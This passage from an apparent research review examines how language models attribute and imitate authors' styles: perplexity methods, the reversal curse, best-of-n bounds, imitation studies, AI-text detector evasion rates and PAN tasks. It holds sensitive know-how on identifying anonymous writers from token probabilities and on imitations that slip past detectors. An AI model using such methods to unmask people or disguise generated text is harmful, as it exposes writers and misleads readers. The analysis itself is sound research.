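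Whole books also make the task easy. Over 50,000 tokens, a lead of 0.05 nats per token would add up to 2,500 nats, so perfect results on novels are weak evidence of accuracy on a 125-word passage. Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025), in *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, used shorter texts and more candidates. They trained a separate copy of one pretrained model further on each candidate's writing, then attributed each disputed text to the author whose copy had the lowest perplexity on it. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token.

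Huang and colleagues tested the method on four collections of news articles, blog posts and film comments. Each had between 13 and 62 candidates, and the blog posts averaged little more than 100 tokens. Overall, the method matched or beat the best earlier ones. It also gives the difference in loss between two authors for every token, which averages 0.05 in the worked example. Huang and colleagues found that content words, especially nouns, carried more evidence of authorship than function words did, contrary to what specialists have long assumed. The finding suggests that a model trained to write like someone learns a good deal about that person's subjects.

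Miralles-González and colleagues found a way to hold most of the content constant. They started from a task that is itself a form of imitation, in which a model sees one example of a plain text rewritten in an author's style and has to restyle another plain text in the same way. To compare two real texts, *t*₁ and *t*₂, they first had a model paraphrase each in the driest, most neutral style possible, giving *N*(*t*₁) and *N*(*t*₂). They then gave a second model the pair *N*(*t*₁) and *t*₁ as an example, followed by *N*(*t*₂), and measured how much probability it assigned to the real *t*₂:

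OSST(*t*₂ | *t*₁) = log *P*[*t*₂ | *N*(*t*₂); *t*₁, *N*(*t*₁)]

OSST stands for one-shot style transfer. The neutral version gives the model the rough content of *t*₂, so the example helps mainly with the wording. If one person wrote both texts, the example should make the wording of *t*₂ easier to predict. The model doesn't have to write anything, because the researchers only read off the probabilities it assigns to the words of *t*₂.

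To attribute a text, Miralles-González and colleagues averaged these scores over each candidate's samples and picked the candidate with the highest average. They tested this on extracts of English fan fiction of at most 384 tokens, including cases where none of the candidates was the author. An 8-billion-parameter model was right 74.67% of the time, compared with 59.39% for STAR, a program trained specifically to match texts by the same author. A 1-billion-parameter model also beat STAR, at about 63%. Larger models generally did better on fiction, but not on a messier collection of corporate emails.

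Comparing just two texts is harder because some texts, such as plain sentences, are easy to predict and score high whoever wrote the example. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting either the text's score with no example or its best score with examples taken from other texts. With this correction, the method beat STAR on pairs of Reddit paragraphs about the same topic, while STAR did better where topic helped identify the author. When the researchers left out the neutral versions, performance fell sharply on the pairs where topic was little help. The method seems to depend on holding the content steady, as one would expect if it measures style.

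It also did much better than asking models of up to 24 billion parameters directly whether two texts had the same author. A model's token probabilities can therefore contain information about authorship that is missing from its answers. Even if a developer stopped a model from answering the question, someone with access to those probabilities could still use its ability to imitate samples to compare authors. A company that runs a chat assistant can withhold the probabilities, but anyone can compute them if the developer publishes the model's weights.

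### What a good imitation does not guarantee

In these three studies, the researchers supplied the names. A model trained on Dickens predicts Dickens well, but it is "the Dickens model" only because someone labelled it. The style transfer scores show which set of samples a text resembles, and a person looks up whose samples they were. Imitation from samples therefore implies, at most, an ability to compare a text with those samples. The Bayes argument gives no reason to think that a model needs a link to a name to continue an unsigned draft in the draft's voice.

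Imitation by name is different because the name can replace the samples. Someone could put "By Joyce Carol Oates" above an unsigned story, measure the probability the model assigns to the story, and repeat this for every name on a list. The name with the highest result, after adjusting for how likely each author was beforehand, would be the likely author. This could work even if the model never named the right author when asked. If a developer blocked attribution but kept imitation of famous writers by name, at least the people who can read the probabilities could still try to identify those writers this way.

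The argument also needs the model's probabilities to be accurate, and a convincing imitation does not prove that they are. Suppose an author begins one sentence in ten with "Look," and a model imitating her begins one in three that way. Readers might find the imitation very like her, but on this habit alone the model's distribution would diverge from that of her real prose by 0.150 nats per sentence. The distribution of a writer who begins only one sentence in a hundred that way would diverge by 0.144 nats, so it would predict her use of the habit slightly better than the imitating model would. A model could also sound exactly like her by reciting a few memorised paragraphs, yet give very low probability to anything new she wrote.

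Training a model as a chat assistant shifts its probabilities towards its default voice. Miralles-González and colleagues calculated their scores with base models, which had not had that training, so their results may not carry over to an assistant, even one that imitates well on request. How well assistants imitate has to be measured, because it can't be deduced from the theory.

Attribution does not require good imitations. The model trained on the true author's books only has to predict the text better than the other models do, even if they all predict it poorly. The small models that matched every novel to its novelist were each trained from scratch on a single author's books.

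### From a name to a style and back

An outsider can use a model to score a text under one name after another, but when a user asks "Who wrote this?", the model has to produce the name itself. What it learned about going from name to text may not help it go from text to name. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that this kind of reversal can fail completely with facts. They trained GPT-3 further on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 facts in each set and 30 paraphrases of each fact.

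The largest model produced the right description 50% of the time when given the name, but never produced the right name when given the description. It gave the right name no more probability than a random name from the same data. The pattern reversed for facts whose description came first in training. For those, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but almost never produced the right description from the name.

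A similar but less extreme asymmetry appeared with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues asked about the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. They could not inspect its training data, so they treated this as tentative evidence. The problem disappears when the fact is in the prompt, so it should not affect a model's ability to compare two texts or imitate samples supplied there.

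The reversal curse suggests that a model might be able to write like someone on request and still be unable to name them from their prose. This would be most likely for a writer whose name appears only above their work. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that training on trillions of tokens does not solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in a collection that size. The link between a minor blogger's name and their writing is presumably one of these rare facts.

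Later work has shown how to overcome the reversal curse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study of how models learn relations, found that showing a model both orders in training made its accuracy in the two directions nearly identical. For authorship, letters signed at the end and articles that quote a passage before naming its author would provide the text-before-author order. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), ordinary next-token training again left reverse accuracy near zero. Training models to fill in masked words worked much better, reaching up to 100% accuracy on the simplest data, but only if the model sometimes had to predict the entity that the reversed question asked for. When the researchers never masked that entity, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test.

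However, a model does not always need training on the reverse order. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added apparently empty statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. A model with a billion parameters then answered about 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none, although it had seen no reversed facts. A developer who removed every signature from the training data therefore could not rule out that the model would learn to identify authors from their prose.

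The problem seems milder in large recent models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing item. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of questions about its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap of about 9 points shrank to 2. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models.

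Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have usually learned the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. If the same is true of authors, a model that cannot produce a writer's name may still pick it from a list. That supports the idea behind *Truesight* of testing models with fixed options. It also fits Desai and colleagues' finding that more reasoning helped mainly with Reddit accounts slightly familiar to the model, although their experiment did not test direction.

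These studies all concern facts, and style may behave differently. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always produce a valid question. A model may have learned that a certain novelist writes long, breathless sentences, but "Who writes long, breathless sentences?" has many correct answers. If the model fails to name her from that habit alone, the clue may be too weak. In that case a longer sample would help, though it would not help a model recall a forgotten parent.

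The reversal curse does not protect people whom current models already name from their writing, and Claude Fable 5.2 can evidently do this for many of the conference reviewers. The curse matters more for what a developer could remove. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside their models and found that the two directions of a fact resembled separate entries, with no simple mathematical step from one to the other. If large models store authorship in the same way, a developer might be able to remove a model's ability to name an author from prose without removing its ability to write in a named author's style. But the study used short facts and models of at most 4 billion parameters, and it could not rule out a more complicated connection between the two entries.

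### From recognition to imitation

A program that recognises authors, such as the text-comparison tool LUAR, may be unable to write, but it could still guide a model that can. Bayes' rule also works in this direction, since *P*(*t* | *a*) is proportional to *P*(*a* | *t*) *P*(*t*). An author's distribution is the general distribution of texts, reweighted by the probability that the author wrote each text. Someone with an ordinary language model and an accurate recogniser could therefore generate many drafts and keep the one that the recogniser rates most likely to be the author's.

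This is called best-of-*n* sampling, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved a limit on how far it can move a model's output. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of how much more probable each text has become, and averages this over the texts that the new procedure produces. The 10-nat lead in the worked example is a quantity of the same kind, with the author's distribution in place of the new procedure and a rival's in place of the original model. For the best of *n* drafts,

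KL ≤ ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which other researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that the true figure can be far lower. If a model has two equally likely outputs, no amount of sampling can move it by more than 0.69 nats. The bound is nearly exact when each possible output is very improbable, as any particular 200-token text is.

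Suppose a model starts out writing like one of the rivals in the worked example, 10 nats away from the author over 200 tokens. Moving that far requires ln *n* to be about 11, which means generating about 60,000 drafts. For 400 tokens and 20 nats, the number rises to 1.3 billion. These figures are minimums, since the recogniser might move the output in a direction other than the author's real style.

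Choosing among a few drafts can look more effective than it is. The best of 16 drafts can beat a single unselected draft up to 94% of the time by the recogniser's own scores, yet choosing it shifts the model's output distribution by at most 1.8 nats. An imitation that nearly always wins this comparison may therefore still be far from the author's style.

Selecting in smaller pieces requires generating much less text. If someone chose the best version of each 20-token piece, each piece would have to contribute about 1 nat, and seven candidates per piece could be enough. Ten pieces would then take 70 short candidates instead of 60,000 full drafts. But the recogniser would have to score fragments that favour the right author by odds of less than 3 to 1 on average, and a tool built for whole texts may be unreliable at that length.

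A developer can avoid selection by using the recogniser's score as a reward in training. The usual method increases a reward *r* while penalising KL divergence from the original model, with a constant *β* as the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, the new probability of a text is proportional to its old probability times *e*^(*r*/*β*). If the reward is ln *P*(*a* | *t*) and *β* is 1, this becomes *P*(*t*) *P*(*a* | *t*), which is Bayes' rule again, and the model would write exactly as the author does. With a smaller *β*, it would favour the texts that are most recognisably the author's and start to exaggerate the author's style. A real recogniser also makes mistakes, and training would reward the model for exploiting them.

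Recognition can therefore help a model to imitate, but mostly during training. If a model wrote ten drafts and used its own ability to recognise the author to choose the best, removing that step would lose at most 1.4 of the 10 nats. The recogniser that supplies a training reward can contribute far more, but it can be a separate program that the developer never releases.

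## Do models write like the authors they recognise?

In theory, a model with accurate probabilities for an author's prose could both imitate and recognise that author. This may not hold for chat assistants, so researchers have measured how well they imitate people. In one experiment that compared the two abilities account by account, imitation mostly succeeded for people the model could also name. Tests with independent judges suggest that models imitate people less well than their ability to name them would imply.

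### One model as imitator and judge

Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and a forum for each, and had it write two comments in the style of each account. They then showed Opus 5.5 each comment and asked it to name the author. They counted an account as a success if Opus 5.5 named it from at least one of the two imitations.

The table groups the accounts by whether Opus 5.5 had already rated them as familiar and whether it had already named them from real comments, and gives the number of successes in each group.

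| | Opus 5.5 had named the account from real comments | Opus 5.5 had not named it |
|---|---|---|
| Rated as familiar | 74 of 166 (45%) | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Not rated as familiar | 5 of 31 (16%) | 0 of 149 (0%) |

Familiarity alone made little difference. Among the familiar accounts, Opus 5.5 succeeded about eleven times as often when it could name the account from real comments as when it couldn't. Desai and colleagues conclude that the same knowledge lets a model recognise a writer and write like them.

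That conclusion is hard to support because the same model wrote and judged the imitations. Opus 5.5 could not name 219 of the familiar accounts from their own comments. Even if it had imitated all 219 flawlessly, it would probably have failed to name them from the imitations too, and the test would have recorded almost no successes.

The 4% is therefore very weak evidence of how well Opus 5.5 imitates people it cannot name. Yet those people matter most for whether the two abilities can be separated. If a model could write like someone it could not name, as the reversal curse suggests it might, then imitation would not require naming. An independent measure, such as the text-comparison program LUAR, could test whether the imitations resemble an account's real comments.

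In nine cases, Opus 5.5 named a familiar account from its own imitation after failing to name it from the real comments, possibly because an imitation can work like a caricature. A model imitating an author will put in as many of the habits that make the author recognisable as it can, while a real comment may contain none of them.

The results are more informative for the 166 familiar accounts that Opus 5.5 could name, because the judge was able to give the right answer for those. It still failed on both imitations for 92 of them (55%), which suggests that Opus 5.5 often recognises an account that it cannot imitate well enough to fool itself. However, it may have named some of these accounts from one unusually revealing comment and would have missed them on another. A fairer comparison would also count how often Opus 5.5 named the author of a fresh real comment from each account.

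Even the 74 successes may have little to do with style. The prompt specified a forum but no subject, so Opus 5.5 generated the content of each comment as well as the wording. If it associated an account in the C++ forum with complaints about one particular library, it could write such a complaint in any style and then name the account because of the library. To rule this out, the researchers could have specified the content of each comment and left only the wording to the model.

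The pattern in the table could also arise without any shared knowledge. A model that has seen thousands of comments by one person has had more chances to learn both to name them and to write like them. Both abilities would then be strongest for the same accounts, even if the model stored them separately. The familiarity rating doesn't fully correct for this, because the accounts that Opus 5.5 could name were probably the most familiar of those it rated as familiar.

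Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures only whether a model attributes an imitation to the author it imitates, and that a human reader might judge differently.

### Human readers as judges

The political writer Richard Hanania tested both abilities on his own writing in *Can AI Replace Me Already?* (2026). He gave Claude Opus 4.7 about 500 words of an unpublished analysis of the *Iliad*, a subject he had never published on, and it named him as the author. He then wrote two short opinion articles, had Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT write their own versions of each, and asked people on X and Substack which of the three versions was his.

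His prompts named the author to imitate, but they also specified what to argue, which comparisons to make and roughly how long the paragraphs should be. The results therefore depend less on whether a model could guess his opinions than if he had given it only a topic.

The first article was about Graham Platner, a candidate in Maine's Democratic primary for the US Senate, and the rise of populism among Democrats. The second was about whether the recent enthusiasm for building more housing would test an economist's theory that vested interests make bad policies hard to reverse.

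| Version that readers attributed to Hanania | Platner article (613 readers) | Housing article (592 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Hanania's own | 67% | 47% |
| Claude's | 18% | 38% |
| ChatGPT's | 16% | 16% |

If the imitations had been perfect, about a third of readers would have picked each version. On the Platner article, readers picked Hanania's version much more often than that. On the housing article, Claude's version came close to Hanania's. Among readers who chose one of those two, 55% chose Hanania's, compared with 79% on the Platner article. Two articles are too few to show why the results differed so much, though the housing article was shorter and gave readers less text to judge from.

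Hanania thought that one sentence in the Platner article had revealed which version was his. In a list of the candidate's scandals, he wrote that insensitive statements about women who allege sexual assault generally don't bother him. Some readers picked his version because of that sentence, and one said that such an opinion would not get past an AI company's safety filters. This clue came from the content, and it reflects what a company allows its model to say as much as what the model has learned about Hanania. The wording was also a clue, because Claude's version mentioned "unhinged Reddit comments" and Hanania says he would never use the word "unhinged".

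Regular readers of Hanania did no better than people who hardly knew his work. Readers' confidence predicted their accuracy better. On the Platner article, 81% of those who were most confident beforehand were right, compared with 48% of those with no confidence. If readers had been comparing each version with their memory of Hanania's prose, his regular readers should have had an advantage. Many were probably looking for signs of AI writing instead, which doesn't require knowing his work.

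People vary widely in how well they can tell AI writing from human writing. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), researchers paid people to label 300 articles as human-written or AI-written. Those who rarely or never used language models did poorly and were overconfident. The majority vote of five people who often used the models for writing was wrong on only one article. A survey of volunteers from social media mixes both kinds of reader, so a result of 47% could mean that an imitation is very good or that many of the readers are inexperienced.

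We can't tell from these results whether Opus 4.7 recognises Hanania better than it imitates him, because they have no common scale. It picked him out from every writer it might have named, while its imitation fooled only a minority of readers. To name him, the model needed enough clues to favour him over other writers and could ignore everything ordinary in the text, whereas passing as him took a whole article without a single phrase that seemed wrong. An imitation with nine of his habits and one use of "unhinged" might be easy to attribute to him and still fail to fool readers.

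### Whether the default voice hides a better imitation

One commenter on Hanania's experiment found the right answers obvious and was surprised that so many readers missed them. The commenter thought Hanania wrote plainly and declaratively, while both models wrote in the slick, clever voice typical of current chat assistants. Claude's version of the Platner article, for example, introduced the candidate with a snappy list of three descriptions.

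The commenter argued that this reflects how companies train their assistants more than what the models have learned. A base model learns to continue any text in the same style, so it should be able to continue a column by Hanania in his style. Post-training then gives the assistant its default voice, and companies have put more effort into making their models good at coding than into letting them write in other voices. If so, the model may already be able to imitate Hanania well, and a different kind of training could bring out that ability.

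The commenter suggested using recognition as the training reward, as in the previous section, with a model such as Opus 4.7 as the recogniser. But when the commenter did a quick check with the imitations from the experiment, Opus 4.7 seemed to attribute them to Hanania too. A model could therefore already score well on that reward in its default voice, so the training would do little to change that voice. The commenter concluded that the training would need a second reward for text that does not look AI-generated.

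The same check casts further doubt on using one model as both imitator and judge. Opus 4.7 apparently accepted articles that most readers rejected, perhaps because they contained arguments Hanania had supplied in the prompts. Judging imitations by whether a model names the target can therefore overrate imitations of people the model can name and underrate imitations of people it cannot.

### Imitating everyday authors from samples

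Studies of imitation from samples avoid some of these problems, because the researchers choose people who are not famous and score the results with separate programs. The largest is *Catch Me If You Can?*, which covers 400 writers of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. Six models imitated these writers, using five samples of each person's writing and a summary of another real text by that person.

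To find out how much the samples helped, they also had four of the models write from the summary alone. The summary contains little of the author's style, so any resemblance to the author in those texts comes mainly from the subject matter.

One of the judges was a program trained on the authors' real writing. For each text, it listed the five most likely authors, and an imitation passed if the target author was among them. The table shows the pass rates for imitations by Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the stronger models in the study, and for real texts.

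| Kind of text | Number of authors | Real texts (%) | Imitations from five samples (%) | Texts from the summary alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 87.7 |
| Emails | 150 | 79.8 | 59.6 | 28.9 |
| Forum posts | 100 | 89.7 | 35.6 | 19.1 |
| Blogs | 100 | 95.5 | 44.3 | 19.6 |

The researchers conclude that models can partly reproduce a personal style in structured writing, such as news and email, but struggle with informal writing. The figures for news give little support to the first half of that conclusion. Imitations scored highest in news, but each journalist tends to return to the same subjects, so the program could identify the right journalist from the subject of an article 88% of the time. The samples added only about 4 points, compared with 31 for emails, 25 for blogs and 16 for forum posts.

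A second judge compared each imitation with the real text behind the summary and decided whether one person had written both. It accepted 97% of Gemini's news articles when the model had seen samples and 94% when it had not. For blogs, it accepted 21% with samples and 10% without. The high news scores again reflect shared content more than good imitation.

The third judge measured how far each text was from a statistical profile of the author, covering features such as vocabulary, punctuation and sentence structure. Real texts were closest to the profile, followed by imitations written from samples and then texts written from the summary alone. This is better evidence that the models picked up some of the authors' style from the samples, though they did not fully match it.

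The fourth judge, a commercial AI-text detector called GPTZero, classified at least 99% of the real texts as human. When Gemini was given samples, between 19% and 54% of its texts passed as human, depending on the genre, compared with less than 2% without samples. GPT-4o's texts rarely passed, except for emails, of which 17% did. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these results come from much weaker systems than the ones that now identify conference reviewers.

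The researchers tried between two and ten samples per prompt, and the scores stayed roughly level. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. On emails, the share that passed the five-author test fell from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models. The researchers suggest that samples on a single topic show too little of the range of an author's style.

### Imitation and copying in product reviews

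Gupta and Ishihara tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, on reviews by 100 Amazon reviewers whose style was unusually consistent. Each model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and had to write a new one in that person's style. The new review had to be about a different kind of product, so the model could not succeed by repeating the reviewer's subject.

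An imitation passed if LUAR scored it as close enough to the samples to count as the same person's work. The models' pass rates below are averages over two versions of the prompt.

| Model | Imitations that passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 |

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. The researchers searched its reviews for sentences that also appeared in the samples. They found 743 exact matches when Gemini was given a simple prompt, and 690 even when a more detailed prompt forbade copying. For comparison, they split each person's six real reviews into two halves and found only 58 exact matches between the halves. In one case, Gemini kept a joke about not having thought of a brand sooner but replaced the toaster company's name with a generic insult.

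Copying lowers the distance that LUAR measures, because the copied sentences are the author's. But copying doesn't show that a model could apply the author's habits to a new sentence. If the researchers had relied on LUAR alone, they would have concluded that Gemini was a far better imitator than the others.

Most of the other models reused fewer of a person's phrases than the person did. People repeat stock expressions from one review to the next, so a good imitation should include some of them. The instruction not to copy may have discouraged reuse, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also reused less than the human benchmark when the prompt didn't include it.

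The models did even worse on average distance than on pass rate. Claude's imitations averaged 0.377 from their targets, slightly more than the 0.371 average between reviews by two different people. Imitations by the OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI models averaged more than 0.43. By this measure, an imitation was on average less like the target's writing than a review by a random stranger.

That result makes more sense if the models wrote in voices of their own, different from those of human reviewers generally, than if they ignored the samples and wrote like an average reviewer. When the researchers mapped all the texts by similarity, each model's reviews formed a cluster, and most of these clusters lay away from the human one. A simple program that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs correctly identified a review's source, either a person or one of the six models, about 87% of the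 time.

Some of that signature may be superficial. Contractions such as "don't" and "it's" were among the program's most useful clues, and several appear twice in the researchers' list, probably because the program counted straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. A human reader would barely notice the difference, and a user could remove it with a find-and-replace.

Reviewers who wrote consistently from one review to the next were easier to imitate, though for DeepSeek's model the relationship was too weak to be statistically reliable. Since the researchers had chosen the most consistent reviewers available, the models would probably do worse with a typical reviewer. How much a reviewer's style differed from everyone else's made no reliable difference to imitation, but it should affect recognition, since an author is easier to pick out when few others write like them. Recognition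 and imitation may therefore work best for different people, although nobody has yet measured both on the same set of authors with an independent judge.

### Imitations and AI-text detectors

In July 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a study of how often imitations get past AI-text detectors. It used 99 well-known authors, split equally between blogging, fiction and science. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by each author, and each model wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject it chose. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same subject from a plain prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. The researchers ran all the passages, each about 500 words, through three commercial detectors.

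| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Plain AI texts missed | Imitations missed | Missed in blogs | Missed in fiction | Missed in science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

The samples changed how the models wrote, since the detectors caught almost everything from the plain prompts but missed at least a tenth of the imitations. They still caught more than 80% of the imitations, and nearly all of those in fiction. Scientific papers may have been the hardest to detect because the genre's conventions leave less room for a model's default style.

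A detector does not check whether an imitation resembles its target. A model asked to write like one blogger could produce a convincing imitation of another, and the detector would be just as likely to miss it. Copying could also help an imitation evade detection. Pangram missed 20% of the imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 5% for each of the other two models, and Gupta and Ishihara had found an earlier Gemini model copying whole sentences. Epoch AI counted verdicts of "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI, as misses, and these made up 12 of Pangram's 30. A passage with copied sentences might well get that verdict, but the published results do not include a check for copying.

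### How much the default voice explains

If the default voice were the only problem with these imitations, reducing it should make them more like their targets. A separate test by Desai and colleagues provides good evidence that the voice exists and is easy to recognise. They had models from 11 companies write stories, news reports and opinion pieces, without asking them to imitate anyone. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, without being given a list of companies. According to its explanations, GPT models favour aphorisms and hedge their claims, Claude's stories tend to end quietly, and Gemini uses many intensifiers and clichés.

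The clusters that Gupta and Ishihara found suggest that much of this voice remains when a model tries to write like someone else. But *Catch Me If You Can?* shows that a text can lose the marks of AI writing without becoming more like the target author's work. When the researchers chose samples of about the same length as the new text, the share of forum posts that GPTZero classified as human rose from 11% to 52%. The share that passed the five-author test stayed at about 35%, and the share that matched the target author's statistical profile fell from 72% to 57%.

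Similarly, when the researchers gave the models the opening of the real text, up to 50 words, and had them continue it, the models sounded less like a chatbot but no more like the author. On blogs, the share that passed as human rose from 9% to 22%, while the share that passed the five-author test fell from 44% to 39%. Part of that fall may be because the researchers scored only the continuation, which gave the program less text to work with.

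These results suggest that the default voice is not the whole explanation, at least when a model has only a few samples of someone's writing. Five short texts may not contain enough information to reproduce a person's style, however flexibly the model writes. The default voice is a more plausible explanation for a prolific writer such as Hanania, because a model may have seen hundreds of his articles in training.

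A direct test would compare a chat assistant with the base model it was trained from. Both would imitate an author, given the same samples or just the author's name, and an independent judge would score the imitations. If the base model's were much better, that would suggest post-training had hidden or partly removed the ability. None of these studies made that comparison. Miralles-González and colleagues used base models, but only to score existing texts.

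### What a gap in performance shows

A model could use the same knowledge to recognise and imitate authors and still recognise some it cannot imitate. Similarly, many people can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone but cannot do an impression of it. Both tasks draw on a memory of how the friend sounds, but the impression also takes vocal control.

Suppose a model has learned the styles of 80 out of 100 authors and can name all 80, but because of its default voice it imitates only half of them well. It scores 80 on recognition and 40 on imitation. If a developer erased what the model knew about 60 of the 80 styles, recognition would fall to 20 and imitation to about 10. A model that stored the two abilities separately could start with the same scores, but a developer could cut its recognition to 20 and leave imitation at 40.

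Nobody could tell these two models apart by comparing their scores before the change. A strong correlation between recognising authors and writing like them wouldn't help either, because seeing more of someone's writing could improve each ability separately.

The gap shows that a model can recognise an author without being able to imitate them well on request. A developer might therefore improve an assistant's imitation by giving it a better range of voices, without making it better at naming authors. Whether a developer could remove the naming without harming the imitation depends on what the two abilities share inside the model.

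## Which writing tasks depend on recognising authors?

Removing a model's ability to name authors can harm only the writing tasks that use that ability. Most everyday writing tasks don't require naming an author, though several require a fine sense of style. The difficult tasks are those that require a model to judge whether two passages sound like the same person, because that judgement can also help someone identify an anonymous writer.

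### Describing and imitating a style

To describe the tone of a letter, a model has to notice features of the text and compare them with how people usually write. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on detecting AI-written text. The organisers had GPT-4o read volunteers' essays and list the traits that made each writer's style unique, phrased as instructions such as "Use very short sentences". Other models then wrote new essays from these instructions and a summary of the original. GPT-4o could list the traits without knowing who the volunteers were, but it is less clear how well the instructions captured each writer. The organisers wanted texts that AI detectors would miss, and the best detector still reached a mean score of 0.99 out of 1.

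Noticing that a letter's writer likes to begin sentences with "Look," takes a finer sense of style than calling the letter formal but impatient. A model that had lost this finer sense could still warn a manager that an email sounds rude.

A model doesn't need an author's name to imitate a style from samples either. When the assistant in *Who Owns the Text?* matched its suggestions to a user's style, users' sense of owning the text rose about 0.43 points, and they used about 5 percentage points more of the AI's text. Without style matching, the suggestions often defaulted to generic professional prose.

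This kind of imitation might survive a limited removal of author comparison, but not a more thorough one. A model that could no longer answer whether two texts share an author might still write in the voice of a sample. It could no longer check its drafts against the sample, but that check added little in the earlier worked example. A more thorough removal would also have to cover the model's token probabilities, which can be used to compare authors. Miralles-González and colleagues did this by measuring how much an example of one text's style helped a model predict another text. If examples no longer had that effect, the model could not imitate them.

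Removing the link between names and styles should make no difference when a model imitates writing samples from a user it has never come across. But samples by a famous writer can lead the model to recall text from its training. Bevendorff and colleagues told models to continue passages from 19th-century novels in the original style without plagiarising. OpenAI's o1-mini still reproduced two paragraphs of Charlotte Brontë's *The Professor* before it wrote anything new.

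Of these tasks, only imitating a named author requires a name, so a model that lost the link between names and styles could no longer do it. Removing only the ability to name a text's author might leave this skill intact, if styles behave like the facts in the reversal curse experiments, which models often learned in only one direction.

### Two kinds of plagiarism detection

Suppose a student copies a passage about coral reefs from a textbook and rewords it. If the teacher has a collection of likely sources, a program can search it for passages with the same content. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into finding the source documents and matching each plagiarised paragraph to the paragraphs it came from. Neither step needs information about the author's style. In the 2025 competition, the organisers inserted AI-written plagiarism into real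 research papers, and simple measures of textual similarity found it fairly easily. For 2026, they planned a harder test with documents that combine several sources or spread one source over several paragraphs.

When a teacher has no sources to compare with an essay, intrinsic plagiarism detection can look for changes of style within it, such as one polished paragraph in a clumsy essay. The task page for PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026) describes this as the only way to detect plagiarism without comparison texts. However, a change of style doesn't prove plagiarism, since the student may have quoted someone or had help with one section.

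PAN is a workshop series that has run competitions on writing style and text reuse since 2007. Since 2016, these have included some version of a task on analysing documents with several authors. *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025* (Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that used Reddit posts about world news, politics, history and legal advice. The organisers combined sentences from different users to make 6,000 documents at each of three levels of difficulty. For each pair of neighbouring sentences, a program had to decide whether the author changed.

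In the easy documents, the topic often changes with the author, so a program can do well without detecting differences in style. The medium documents vary less in topic. In the hard ones, every sentence is about the same topic and the authors write in similar styles.

The organisers scored programs by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers, "change" and "no change". The F1 score for an answer combines how often the program is right when it gives that answer with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect program scores 1. A program that always answers "no change" scores only about 0.44, although it is right at roughly four boundaries in five.

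The best scores among twelve teams were 0.959 on the easy set, 0.825 on the medium set and 0.830 on the hard set. The previous year's best scores were higher, at 0.991, 0.887 and 0.863, but those programs compared whole paragraphs, which contain much more evidence of style than single sentences.

These results may overstate how well the programs recognise style. For 2026, PAN switched to fan fiction, stories by amateur writers that reuse characters and settings from existing works. Sung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, tested the same kinds of system on both collections. One was built on DeBERTa, a language model that analyses text but does not write it, as were the best programs on the medium and hard sets in 2025. The other systems used a version of Mistral-7B that turns text into lists of numbers. The table gives each system's macro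 F1 scores.

| System | Reddit, medium | Reddit, hard | Fan fiction, medium | Fan fiction, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.633 | 0.735 |
| Mistral before training to match authors | 0.790 | 0.731 | 0.613 | 0.676 |
| Mistral after training to match authors | 0.830 | 0.762 | 0.682 | 0.740 |
| The same, with more neighbouring sentences | 0.845 | 0.772 | 0.707 | 0.743 |
| DeBERTa and Mistral combined, with more neighbouring sentences | 0.858 | 0.844 | 0.718 | 0.769 |

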